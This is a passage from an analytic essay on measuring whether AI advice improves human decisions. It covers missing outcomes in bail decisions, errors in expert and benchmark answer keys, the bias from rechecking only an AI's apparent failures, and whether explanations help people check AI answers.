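Suppose a judge decides 100 cases without advice. She releases 70 defendants, of whom 56 return to court and 14 do not, and she detains the other 30. If the right decision is to release everyone who would return and detain everyone who would not, she was right about 56 of the 70 releases. Any number of the 30 detentions could have been right, so her accuracy is between 56% and 86%.

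Now suppose an AI would have detained 10 of the people the judge released and released 10 of the people she detained. Of the 10 she released, 6 failed to return, so the AI was right about 6 and the judge about 4. We can't observe whether the 10 she detained would have returned. If all of them would have, the AI made 12 more correct decisions than the judge, and if none would have, it made 8 fewer.

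Scoring the judge and the AI on only the 70 released defendants would leave out every detention, including any on which the judge was right and the AI wrong. The AI would look slightly better on this measure, with 58 right to the judge's 56.

Another approach is to assume that a detained defendant would have behaved like a released one with the same recorded details. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains why this can mislead. Judges may act on information that the records do not contain, such as how a defendant behaves at the hearing. Two defendants with the same recorded details may then differ in whatever led the judge to detain one of them.

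*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reviews two ways to deal with missing outcomes. Where courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, a lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have detained, and their outcomes supply some of the missing data. Researchers have also assumed that a defendant whom experts would consistently detain would have failed if released. This second method treats the experts' agreement as the truth, so it cannot show that an AI was right to disagree with them.

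Some gaps remain even with many judges. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that certain offenders may be ineligible for bail, so no similar defendants are released. When the judge knows things that the data omit, researchers often can only give a range of possible results. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges for particular ways of weighing errors, and gets exact results only by assuming that the recorded data account for which outcomes are missing.

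### A randomised trial of advice to judges

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that random assignment solves part of the problem. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first hearing chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail. The advice to the judge came from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points formula much simpler than a modern AI system. It uses age and nine facts about criminal history to score the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

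A computer calculated the PSA for every case, and the researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw it. The judge always made the final decision. The judge might also have a police officer's affidavit or hear from the defence lawyer about the defendant's job and family. The analysis covers 1,891 first-arrest cases.

The researchers counted a signature bond as correct if the defendant would commit no new crime under it, and cash bail as correct if he would. The records show the errors in which a signature bond was followed by a new crime, but nobody can observe the errors in which cash bail was set for someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond.

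To see how they got around this problem, suppose the same judge decides another 100 cases with advice, and that cases were assigned to the two groups at random.

| | Released and returned | Released and did not return | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 56 | 14 | 30 |
| Judge with advice | 60 | 12 | 28 |

Let *N* be the number of defendants in each group who would return if released. Random assignment makes *N* about the same in both groups. The judge wrongly detained *N* − 56 people without advice and *N* − 60 with it, so advice prevented four wrong detentions, whatever *N* is. It also prevented two wrong releases. The judge made six fewer errors with advice, although nobody knows her accuracy in either group. In general:

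change in errors = change in wrong releases − change in correct releases

Imai (2025), one of the researchers, gives the counts needed for this calculation in slides for a talk with the same title as the article.

| | Signature bond, new crime | Signature bond, no new crime | Cash bail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 211 | 494 | 238 | 943 |
| Judge with PSA | 202 | 503 | 243 | 948 |

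With the PSA, wrong signature bonds fell from 22.4% to 21.3% of cases and correct ones rose from 52.4% to 53.1%, so the error rate fell by about 1.7 percentage points. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 9 points fewer errors to 5.5 points more. (The article reports new crimes in 25% of cases and the slides in 28%, so the data may differ slightly.) Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjusted for the characteristics of each case, found no significant change in either kind of error. They call their estimates relatively precise, but the rough interval includes changes of several points in either direction.

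The comparison depends on four assumptions:

- Chance decided whether the judge saw the PSA.
- Every case could have ended up in either group.
- Showing the PSA affected the defendant only through the judge's decision. This would fail if a judge told a defendant about a bad score and the warning changed his behaviour.
- The advice in one case did not affect decisions in others.

The trial's design ensures that the first two assumptions hold. The last is less certain, because the same judge decided cases with and without the PSA and could have learned to imitate it. That would make the two groups more alike and hide some of the PSA's effect. The researchers used only first arrests to make this assumption more plausible.

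### Scoring the AI alone when it never decided

The PSA never decided a case alone in the trial, but its recommendation exists for every case. Where it matched the judge's decision, both were right or both were wrong, so comparing their accuracy depends only on the cases where they disagreed. In the group where judges received no advice, the PSA recommended cash bail in 195 cases where the judge chose a signature bond, and the records show what those defendants did. In another 89 cases (9.4%), the PSA recommended a signature bond but the judge set cash bail, so the records don't show what the defendants would have done on a signature bond.

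Those 89 cases could all count for the PSA or all against it, so the difference between its error rate and the judge's could lie anywhere within a range of about 19 percentage points. Such disagreements were rarer in the group with advice, at 7.4%. Because the two groups are comparable, the researchers could combine them and narrow the range to 15 points or less.

Even so, they could show that the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did. The number of signature bonds that would have been followed by a new crime generally did not differ significantly. The judge's unaided decisions were clearly preferable only if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one signature bond followed by a new crime. At lower ratios the evidence was inconclusive, and it did not favour the PSA at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. The researchers' statement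 that the PSA is less accurate than the judge is therefore well supported for unnecessary cash bail, but not for the overall error rate.

They ran the same comparison with Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and again found more unnecessary cash bail. They gave the model only the facts that go into the PSA, so the result is weak evidence about how a current model would do with the full case file.

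Judges paid some attention to the advice, agreeing with the PSA in 69.9% of cases when they didn't see it and 75.5% when they did. As with the radiologists in the X-ray experiment, their decisions moved towards the advice without becoming measurably better. These results are interim, based on about 40% of the cases enrolled, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method.

### Is a new crime the right test of a bail decision?

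The method defines the right decision by what a defendant would do on a signature bond. Because it doesn't account for what he would do on cash bail, it produces some odd results.

| New crime on signature bond? | New crime on cash bail? | Decision counted as right | Effect of cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Signature bond | None |
| Yes | No | Cash bail | Prevents a crime |
| Yes | Yes | Cash bail | None |
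| No | Yes | Signature bond | Leads to a crime |

In the third row, cash bail counts as the right decision although it prevents nothing. Such cases may be fairly common, because people who pay cash bail go free. In the group without advice, 53 of the 238 people given cash bail committed new crimes. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what would happen under both options. But nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so an answer key based on both would need stronger assumptions.

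The recorded outcome is also a proxy. Police miss some crimes, and they make more arrests in some neighbourhoods. A defendant from a heavily policed area is more likely to have a long record and more likely to be arrested again. A formula based on past records can look accurate partly because both its inputs and the outcomes used to score it reflect where the police were.

Chance also limits accuracy. If every defendant had a 25% risk of committing a new crime, the most accurate policy under this key would be to release them all, and it would still be wrong 25% of the time. Those errors would not be evidence of poor judgement. A comparison between randomised groups can still detect whether advice helps, but the gap between a group's accuracy and 100% doesn't measure how much better anyone could do.

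Finally, judges have aims besides preventing crime. A judge may know that a defendant is quite likely to shoplift again and still release him, because the defendant would lose his job if jailed. The release counts as an error in the key if the defendant is rearrested, even though the judge predicted his behaviour correctly.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes an alternative, which is to score how bad each final outcome and each decision is and compare the totals. This avoids the missing labels because it uses only events that happened. In the counts from Imai's slides, new crimes under either decision went from 28.0% of cases without the PSA to 27.3% with it, and cash bail went from 25.2% to 25.6%. Both differences could easily be due to chance. If they had been larger, whether the PSA improved decisions would have depended on how many cash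 bail orders are worth accepting to prevent one crime, which is both a political and a statistical question.

### Experts as the answer key

Expert consensus is convenient because experts can label any case, but the consensus may depend heavily on which experts are asked. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight professional scorers marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep visible in recordings of brain activity. Each scored about three hours of sleep from each of two patients, then revised their marks after seeing an AI's suggestions.

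The researchers scored the results against two answer keys. The clinic's key came from routine work at a German hospital, where one expert labelled each recording. About five experts contributed labels to the full dataset, and the AI learned from their labels on other patients.

The consensus key combined the clinic's labels with the eight participants' unaided marks. The researchers grouped marks within about ten seconds of each other and dropped any that only one person had made. A statistical procedure then estimated how likely each group was to be a real arousal, starting from the assumption that all nine scorers were highly reliable. It re-estimated each scorer's reliability from how well her marks matched the likely arousals, used the new reliabilities to update the likelihoods, and repeated these two steps until the estimates settled.

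The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of the marks a scorer made that match the key with the share of the key's arousals that the scorer found. A perfect score is 1.

| | Clinic's key | Consensus key |
|---|---|---|
| Scorers alone | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Scorers with AI | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| AI alone | 0.70 | 0.51 |

Judged by the clinic's key, the scorers did considerably better with the AI's help, but the AI did better still on its own, and all the differences were statistically significant. When the consensus key was used instead, the AI's help made no difference, and there were no significant differences among the scorers alone, the scorers with the AI, and the AI alone.

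The AI marked the same 210 arousals in both comparisons, of which 130 matched the clinic's key and 73 matched the consensus key. More matched the clinic's key because it contained more arousals, 160 compared with 76. Scorers who accepted the AI's suggestions moved towards the clinic's habit of marking many events. Much of this shift counted as improvement under the clinic's key, but most of it counted as false alarms under the consensus key.

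Kraft and colleagues regard the consensus key as less likely to favour any one approach. But it is also biased, because the unaided scorers helped create the key that was then used to compare them with the AI. The researchers could have reduced this bias by scoring each participant against a consensus of the other eight experts. A key from a panel that took no part in the experiment would be better still.

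The AI's settings also affected its rank. The researchers had tuned it to miss as few arousals as possible, which led to more false alarms. A stricter threshold would have raised its score on the consensus key from 0.51 to 0.59, slightly above the scorers' average, but the researchers chose that threshold after seeing the test data.

If an AI matches a panel's verdict more often than individual experts do, that can show it is better than a typical expert, but not that it is better than the panel. Whenever the AI is right and the panel is wrong, it is marked wrong, so a perfect AI would score lower than one that copied the panel's mistakes.

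To find out whether an AI is better than the panel, researchers need evidence that doesn't come from the panel. A stronger test may exist for most medical images, but not for arousals, because the rules for reading the recording define what an arousal is. Researchers could still check whether the AI's count predicts patients' daytime sleepiness or response to treatment better than the panel's count does.

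### When experts have good reasons to disagree

The nine sleep scorers agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance, with a score of 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The calculation covered only moments that at least two people had marked, so it left out the long stretches where everyone agreed that nothing had happened. Still, the scorers' habits clearly differed, since one made 212 marks on the two recordings and another made 48.

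Experts may disagree because somebody missed something, because the evidence is ambiguous, or because they apply different standards. On some tasks, they also have different values. For example, moderators who all understand an online comment may still disagree about whether it is toxic if it contains a slur that members of a group use among themselves. Guerdan and colleagues note that such labels can vary with who the raters are, the context and the wording of the instructions.

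Suppose six of ten moderators call a comment toxic and four do not. An answer key with one label per comment records it as toxic. A participant who agrees with the four is then scored as wrong, and if the AI gave the majority's answer, she also appears to have rejected good advice. If AI advice makes participants agree with the majority more often, their measured accuracy rises, even if they have only learned to predict the popular opinion.

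Researchers can also keep the whole distribution of labels. They can ask participants what share of moderators would call the comment toxic, and compare the answers with 60%. They can also score each decision by the share of moderators who agree with it. If every comment in the study divides moderators six to four, nobody can average more than 60% on that measure, so an AI that scores 58% is close to the best possible score. The main drawback is that each comment needs many labels. With only ten moderators, an observed share of 60% could reflect a true share anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

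Adjudication means that a senior expert or a panel reviews the disputed cases and settles on one answer. This works well when the disagreement comes from a mistake, such as an overlooked fracture or a misread date, but when experts hold different standards, the adjudicator just imposes her own. Researchers should keep the original votes so that readers can see which cases were disputed. They should also hide the AI's answers from the adjudicators, who might otherwise defer to the AI and make it look more accurate than it is.

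Researchers can also score the same decisions under several defensible rules and report whether the conclusion changes. In the sleep study, the rule mattered even when answers were compared only with the clinic's key. Doctors mostly use the number of arousals per hour, so the total can matter more than whether each mark is in the right place. The AI found individual arousals better than the assisted scorers did, but it overestimated the total by roughly 10 to 40%. When scorers worked alone first and then reviewed the AI's suggestions with explanations, their totals were on average closer to the clinic's than the AI's were.

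Using several rules also gives researchers more chances to find a favourable result, so they should name the main rule in advance. Kraft and colleagues chose the clinic's key in advance, so their main finding is that AI assistance improved the scorers' performance against that key. A hospital whose own experts mark fewer arousals would have less reason to expect a benefit.

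## How accurate must the answer key be?

The better the AI, the more accurate the answer key has to be. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong. If the AI is wrong on half the cases, about nine in ten of its apparent errors are real. If the AI is wrong on only 3% of cases, most of its apparent errors are mistakes in the key.

### How key errors change the scores

Let *a* be the true accuracy of a person or an AI, and *q* the share of labels in the key that are correct. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the key's errors are unrelated to the mistakes of whoever is answering. An answer can match the key in two ways. Both can be right, with probability *aq*, or both can be wrong, with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*). With only two options, two wrong answers are always the same answer. So:

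measured accuracy = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *q*) + (2*q* − 1)*a*

The second form shows that the measured difference in accuracy is the true difference multiplied by 2*q* − 1. With a 90% accurate key, this factor is 0.8, so a true gain of 4 points appears as 3.2 points. A perfect AI would score 90% against the same key.

The effect on the AI's apparent errors is much larger. On 100 questions, an AI that is truly 85% accurate appears to make 22 errors. The AI is wrong on 13.5 of these, but on the other 8.5, or 39%, the AI is right and the key is wrong.

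| AI's true accuracy | Measured accuracy | Share of apparent errors that are key errors | Key accuracy needed to cut that share to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66.0% | 21% | 95.5% |
| 85% | 78.0% | 39% | 98.1% |
| 97% | 87.6% | 78% | 99.7% |

To meet the standard in the last column, the key's error rate must be roughly one-seventh to one-ninth of the AI's. Shi and colleagues set a 90% minimum for their datasets, which was more reasonable for them than it would be for most studies because they also required a screening model to score below 70%.

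When a question has many possible answers, a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong label, so measured accuracy is close to true accuracy times the key's accuracy (*aq*). With a 90% accurate key, a 4-point gain is measured as 3.6 points. But many of the answers marked wrong are actually correct: 36% for an AI that is 85% accurate, and 76% for one that is 97% accurate.

### Catching errors that the AI did not make

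A person who accepts the AI's advice whenever it is right and rejects it whenever it is wrong catches every error. Under a 90% accurate key, however, she would appear to catch only 61% of the errors of the 85% accurate AI and 22% of the errors of the 97% accurate one. In the other cases, the AI was right and the key was wrong, so the study would count her correct decision to accept the advice as over-reliance.

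Errors in the answer key can also make the opportunity look larger than it is. In the earlier pairing of a 70% accurate person with a 98% accurate AI, the opportunity was 1.4 points and the risk was 29.4. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a tenth of the risk cases look like opportunity cases, and the apparent opportunity rises to 4.2 points. In 70% of these apparent opportunity cases, the person has made the same mistake as the key. A rule that sent all of them to the person would therefore raise the team's measured score but lower its true score.

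Researchers who enrich a sample with AI errors are especially likely to include cases where the answer key is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, treating later relabelling by people as the truth. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of all the images, 28% of those that one common classifier got wrong, and 61% of those that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Researchers who pick cases because several models fail on them may therefore find that most of the apparent AI errors in their sample are really errors in the key.

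### When the key shares one side's mistakes

So far we have assumed that errors in the answer key are unrelated to the participants' or the AI's mistakes, which is often unrealistic. If crowdworkers labelled the cases, they may have been misled by the same details as the crowdworkers in the experiment. If annotators started from a model's suggestions, they may have left in mistakes that a similar model repeats during the study.

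The table uses the 100-case example again, with each case treated as a two-option question. Each of the three faulty keys has ten wrong labels. In the human-like key, all ten are on questions the person gets wrong (eight that only the AI gets right and two that both get wrong). In the AI-like key, all ten are on questions the AI gets wrong (five that only the person gets right and five that both get wrong).

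| Key | Human | AI | AI's lead | Opportunity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 70 | 85 | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Unrelated errors | 66 | 78 | 12 | 9.5 | 21.5 |
| Human-like errors | 80 | 79 | −1 | 16 | 15 |
| AI-like errors | 70 | 95 | 25 | 3 | 28 |

All three faulty keys are 90% accurate, but the person scores slightly higher than the AI under one and 25 points lower under another. Researchers therefore need to know which answers are wrong as well as how many. The sleep study may be an example, since the AI had learned from the clinic's labellers and was ahead only under the clinic's key.

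Agreement among several AI labellers is weak protection against errors in the answer key, because the labellers can share mistakes too. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, a 2026 audit of research on human-AI teams, had models from two families screen papers without the full text. Even when the models were unanimous, their decision differed from the full-text label in 32% of cases. Automatic checks can fail in the same way. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) identifies errors in policy-based tasks that were shared by the process that generated the reference answers and the process that replayed them.

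### What audits have found

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians for the research organisation Epoch AI. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350, which left 338.

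Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that all scores rose while the rankings stayed similar. The top model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 87% on the easier tiers and 88% on the hardest. If every error had made the recorded answer wrong, a perfect model could have scored only about 58% on the old key. A model that solves one problem in twenty would have lost about two points to the same errors.

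Answer keys for easy questions contain errors too. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned fifteen older benchmarks on which models' scores seemed to have plateaued. In one set of 300 arithmetic word problems, they removed 27 badly written questions and corrected three answers. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions or labels accounted for more than half of the models' failures. With the cleaned keys, they also found real failures on simple questions, which people had been dismissing as noise.

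Three audits from 2026 cover harder material. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues checked Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert questions that Xu and colleagues used in their study of human-AI complementarity. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists at Yale and elsewhere examine six physics benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* covers a set of programming tasks scored by automated tests.

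| Audit | Who checked what | Faults | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | AI-assisted and human review of FrontierMath | 42% of problems | Higher for all models |
| Vendrow and colleagues | The researchers, on questions that at least one model got wrong | 30 of 300 in the arithmetic set | Over half of failures disappeared on most benchmarks |
| Zhai and colleagues | Experts, helped by models, on all 2,500 questions | 1,143 revised, 689 unresolved | Up 7 to 10 points on average |
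| Ansari and colleagues | Physicists, mostly on questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed | 289 of 308 recorded errors were not the model's | From 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam |
| OpenAI | The 27.6% of tasks that models often failed | At least 59.4% of those tasks | OpenAI stopped using the benchmark |

These figures measure different things. Each of the 1,143 revisions by Zhai and colleagues could be to the question, the worked solution or the answer, so the total is not a count of wrong answers. The physicists' 289 cases include 95 in which the key was right but the grading program rejected a correct answer, often because the model had written the same formula in a different form.

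Audits of the same key can also disagree. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another programming benchmark, are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%, based on an independent check of the whole set. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of a broken task.

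### Why rechecking only the AI's apparent errors inflates its score

Most of these audits concentrated on questions that models had failed. This finds faults efficiently, but the resulting corrections can only raise a model's score. The AI in the earlier example is truly 85% accurate but scores 78% under a 90% accurate key. If experts perfectly recheck its 22 apparent errors per 100 questions, they restore 8.5 correct answers and raise its score to 86.5%. This is 1.5 points too high because the key's remaining errors are all on questions where the AI gave the same wrong answer, which the experts did not recheck.

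A recheck can leave the AI's score too high by much more than 1.5 points. With the AI-like key in the earlier table, it would find no mistakes in the key, because all five of the AI's apparent errors would be real. The AI would keep its score of 95%, ten points above its true accuracy.

Guo shows how much this can matter in real data. On the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier model could not classify, the best model scored 62.5%. Its score rose by 8.0 points when the answer key accepted the classes people found in each image as well as the original label. It rose by 1.0 point when the key accepted only the classes people found (from 64.3% to 65.3%, on the images that contained any valid class), and the confidence interval included zero. The model had also been getting credit for naming objects that were not in the picture, and rechecking only its failures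 would have kept that credit.

The same bias affects *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, a 2026 study of questions about images, because a judge reviewed only the answers that had been marked wrong. This review could not lower scores, which rose by 7.5 to 10.8 points on one benchmark and 3.4 to 6.1 on another.

In the physics audit, the experts dropped 86 of the 202 Humanity's Last Exam questions, all of which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in runs separate from the scored ones. If the model also got no credit for those 86 in the scored runs, dropping them would by itself raise its score from 47.3% to about 82%. GPT-5.6-Sol gained more than either of the other two leading models, and its lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 points to 3.0. Ansari and colleagues reply, fairly, that the model had often solved the dropped questions correctly. On another benchmark, they examined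 all 50 questions and kept 49, and the score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. So the old scores were clearly too low, but the size of the correction on Humanity's Last Exam and the ranking of the models are less certain.

In a study of assisted decisions, this bias distorts the main comparison. Researchers who recheck the AI's failures but not those of unaided people will overstate the AI's lead. Even if they apply the corrected key to everyone, its remaining errors will make some true opportunity cases look like failures by the person.

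### How to check a key

Many studies with human participants use fewer than a hundred cases, and the researchers can have experts check all of them. With a larger set, they should check the disagreements and a random sample of the rest. The unaided human and AI answers show where to look first. In the 100-case example with ten unrelated key errors, the errors fall as follows:

| Who disagrees with the key | Cases | Key errors among them |
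|---|---|---|
| Both the human and the AI | 12.5 | 6.2 (50%) |
| Only the AI | 9.5 | 2.3 (24%) |
| Only the human | 21.5 | 0.8 (4%) |
| Neither | 56.5 | 0.7 (1%) |

The last row is easy to skip, but AI-like or human-like errors in the key would do the most unnoticed damage there. The random sample from that row has to be large enough to be informative. If experts check 100 cases and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%. Researchers should also weight each error they find by the number of cases it represents, as with an enriched sample.

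The adjudicators shouldn't know which answer came from the AI, the participants or the original key. A sound procedure is to have two experts answer the question separately, and then show them the competing answers in random order, without the explanations, whose style might reveal which answer came from the AI. The experts also need to be able to say that the question has no clear answer. Zhai and colleagues had two teams propose repairs independently, but the experts who made the final choice also saw evidence from models, which may have biased the revised key towards AI answers.

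Adjudicators make mistakes too, and researchers can measure how many by mixing in cases with known answers. Guo did this with an annotator who saw no model outputs. The annotator missed 4 of 14 known wrong labels but never flagged a correct one, so the counts of wrong labels were probably too low.

AI is useful for flagging suspicious cases but less reliable for making the final decision. In the same study, two leading models together found only one of the 14 wrong labels that the annotator identified in a sample from another image set. Letting AI rewrite faulty questions is even riskier. In *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), three models repaired questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions, and an automated check found new flaws in 56 to 68% of the revised questions.

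Some cases will stay unresolved, as 689 did in Humanity's Last Exam. Dropping them is simple, but the remaining cases may be easier, and the result depends on how many are dropped. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) removed flagged tasks from five benchmarks and found that average scores rose on all of them, and rose more when it also removed tasks with minor faults. Researchers can instead report the main comparison under the original key, under the corrected key, and with the unresolved cases counted first in the AI's favour and then against it.

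Researchers must set the rules for checking and correcting the answer key before anyone sees the results by condition. The rules should state which cases the experts will check, what counts as an error, when to repair a question and when to drop it, and which key is the main one. Any change must apply to the human alone, the AI alone and the human with AI on the same cases. Without these rules, researchers who hope to find complementary performance can keep checking labels until the human with AI scores higher than either alone, then stop. If the human with AI beats the AI alone under the original key but not under the corrected one, the study has not established complementary performance.

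## Do explanations help people tell right advice from wrong?

Explanations can help people tell right advice from wrong when they provide a practical way to check the answer. Many explanations only make people more willing to follow the AI. If the AI is more accurate than they are, simply following it more often raises their scores, and researchers who report only overall accuracy can mistake this for better judgement.

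Researchers variously claim that explanations persuade people, reflect how the AI reached its answer, or let a person check the answer. An explanation can do one of these without the others, and only letting a person check the answer directly supports better decisions.

### One wrong answer with three explanations

Suppose an employee leaves work at 9:30 p.m. and asks an AI whether her company will pay for a taxi home. The AI wrongly says yes. It could add any of these explanations:

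- **Persuasive:** "Companies usually pay for travel after a late shift, because public transport is less safe at night." This is plausible, but she can't use it to find out what her own company does.
- **True to how the AI decided:** "You wrote that you assumed the taxi was covered, and I went along with that." If this really produced the answer, it is an accurate account. It might make her suspicious, but it doesn't tell her what the policy is.
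- **Checkable:** "The travel policy reads: 'Staff who work past 10 p.m. may claim a taxi home.'" She can find the sentence in the policy and see that the AI's answer is wrong.

The quotation is useful to her because it supports the AI's answer so poorly. If the policy made an exception two paragraphs later, the quotation would be less useful, because she could confirm that it was accurate and still reach the wrong conclusion.

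In the 100-case example, the person scored 81 with the AI's advice. The table shows what might happen if the advice came with a persuasive or a checkable explanation. As before, she gets the 62 shared cases right and the 7 shared failures wrong.

| | Keeps her right answer when the AI is wrong (of 8) | Accepts the AI's right answer when she is wrong (of 23) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 6 | 13 | 81 |
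| Persuasive explanation | 4 | 18 | 84 |
| Checkable explanation | 7 | 20 | 89 |

The persuasive explanation raises her score by 3 points even though she catches fewer of the AI's errors, but she still scores below the AI's 85. A checkable explanation might help her correctly answer some of the 7 cases that she and the AI both got wrong, because seeing that the AI's answer is wrong would give her a reason to look further.

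### Why liking an explanation is a poor test of it

Experiments with real decisions are expensive, so researchers have often asked people to predict what the AI will say or to report how much they trust it instead. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared these cheaper tests with actual decisions.

Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. The question was whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients, and a simulated AI answered correctly for 75% of the photographs. Its explanations either showed four similar plates with known fat content or listed the ingredients it recognised. In one experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 people made the decision themselves, 65 of them with explanations.

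| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Share of people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the prediction test, accuracy did not differ between the two kinds of explanation, but people who made real decisions caught significantly more of the AI's errors when they saw similar plates than when they saw ingredient lists. They still preferred and trusted the ingredient lists. A researcher who relied on their ratings would have chosen the explanation that helped people catch fewer errors.

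Buçinca and colleagues think attention explains the difference. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can make their own decision without reading it. When 11 other people made the decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction test. Talking about each decision may have made them pay more attention, so asking participants to think aloud can change the behaviour under study.

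Explanations helped in this experiment. People scored 46% with no AI, 68% with its answer alone and 74% with its answer and an explanation. But 74% is just below the 75% the AI scored by itself, and people without the AI did no better than chance. Some of the benefit probably came from people actually checking the AI's answers. For example, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the photographs could see the mistake.

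### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a human-AI team outperform both the person and the AI working alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. In its main example, an AI says that there is a way through a maze and draws the path. Finding a path may take a long time, but following one with a finger takes seconds. The person can accept every answer whose path works and spend her time on the rest.

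Even in the maze task, the drawn path only lets a decision-maker confirm a correct answer. If the path crosses a wall, she knows the explanation is wrong, but the AI's answer could still be right because another path might exist. Fok and Weld also predict that a single drawn path would be little help if the question were which of three exits is closest. The AI would need to draw the shortest path to each exit for her to compare.

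Two explanations can have the same format and differ in whether they help people check the AI's advice. A highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia can settle a factual question. But if an AI calls a film review positive and highlights the words "surprisingly quiet", the reader sees what may have influenced the AI and still has to decide whether the writer liked the film.

An AI can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, so a visibly bad explanation doesn't reliably mean the advice is wrong. A doctor who sees that an AI based its diagnosis on a mark outside the lung may reject the diagnosis even if the patient has the disease.

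To support their theory, Fok and Weld reviewed earlier studies of explanations. They identified five in which explanations appeared to produce complementary performance, and argued that people could check the answers in all five. The tasks included mazes, trivia and questions about long texts. In three other experiments, including two by Bansal and colleagues, teams outperformed both the person and the AI working alone, with or without explanations.

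This evidence is only suggestive, because the five studies differ from the others in ways besides whether people could check the answers, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. A stronger test would keep the task and the AI's answers the same and randomly assign people to explanations that take more or less time to check.

### Can an explanation help if nobody can check it?

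Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, dispute that verifiability is what makes explanations useful. They treat an explanation as information and measure its value by how much it improves decisions. Their method compares three quantities:

- **Theoretic value** is the best score anyone could get from all the information in a case, minus the best score possible knowing only how common each answer is.
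- **Human-complementary value** is the best score from all that information, minus the best score a statistical rule could get from people's decisions without the explanation.
- **Behavioural value** is people's actual score with the explanation, minus their score without it.

Suppose half the reviews in a study are fake, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. The text contains enough information to score 90%, and a rule that uses people's decisions scores 58%. The theoretic value is then 40 points (90 − 50), and the human-complementary value is 32 (90 − 58). If the explanation raises people's accuracy by 8 points, they have gained a quarter of the human-complementary value. If that value had been only 2 points, no explanation could have helped much, and researchers could have learned this from a pilot study without explanations.

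Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from the case and the AI's answer gives a perfect reasoner no new information, because she already has everything used to produce it. Such an explanation can help real people only because they miss some of that information or use it badly. The proof does not cover an AI that searches the web and finds facts the person didn't have.

People leave a lot of information unused. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measured this on a task where a flickering face was one of the clues. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions still contained only 30%.

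Guo and colleagues then reanalysed two earlier experiments. On the sentiment tasks of Bansal and colleagues, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. On fake hotel reviews, all three kinds of explanation helped:

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights on the words that influenced the AI | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Two similar reviews | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
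| Highlights on random words | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, so their benefit most likely came from making people more willing to follow the AI. The AI scored about 36 points higher than unaided people in that study, so a 20-percentage-point increase in how often people accepted its answers, right or wrong, would be enough to produce a 7-point gain. The real highlights did only 3 points better than the random ones, and the two intervals overlap.

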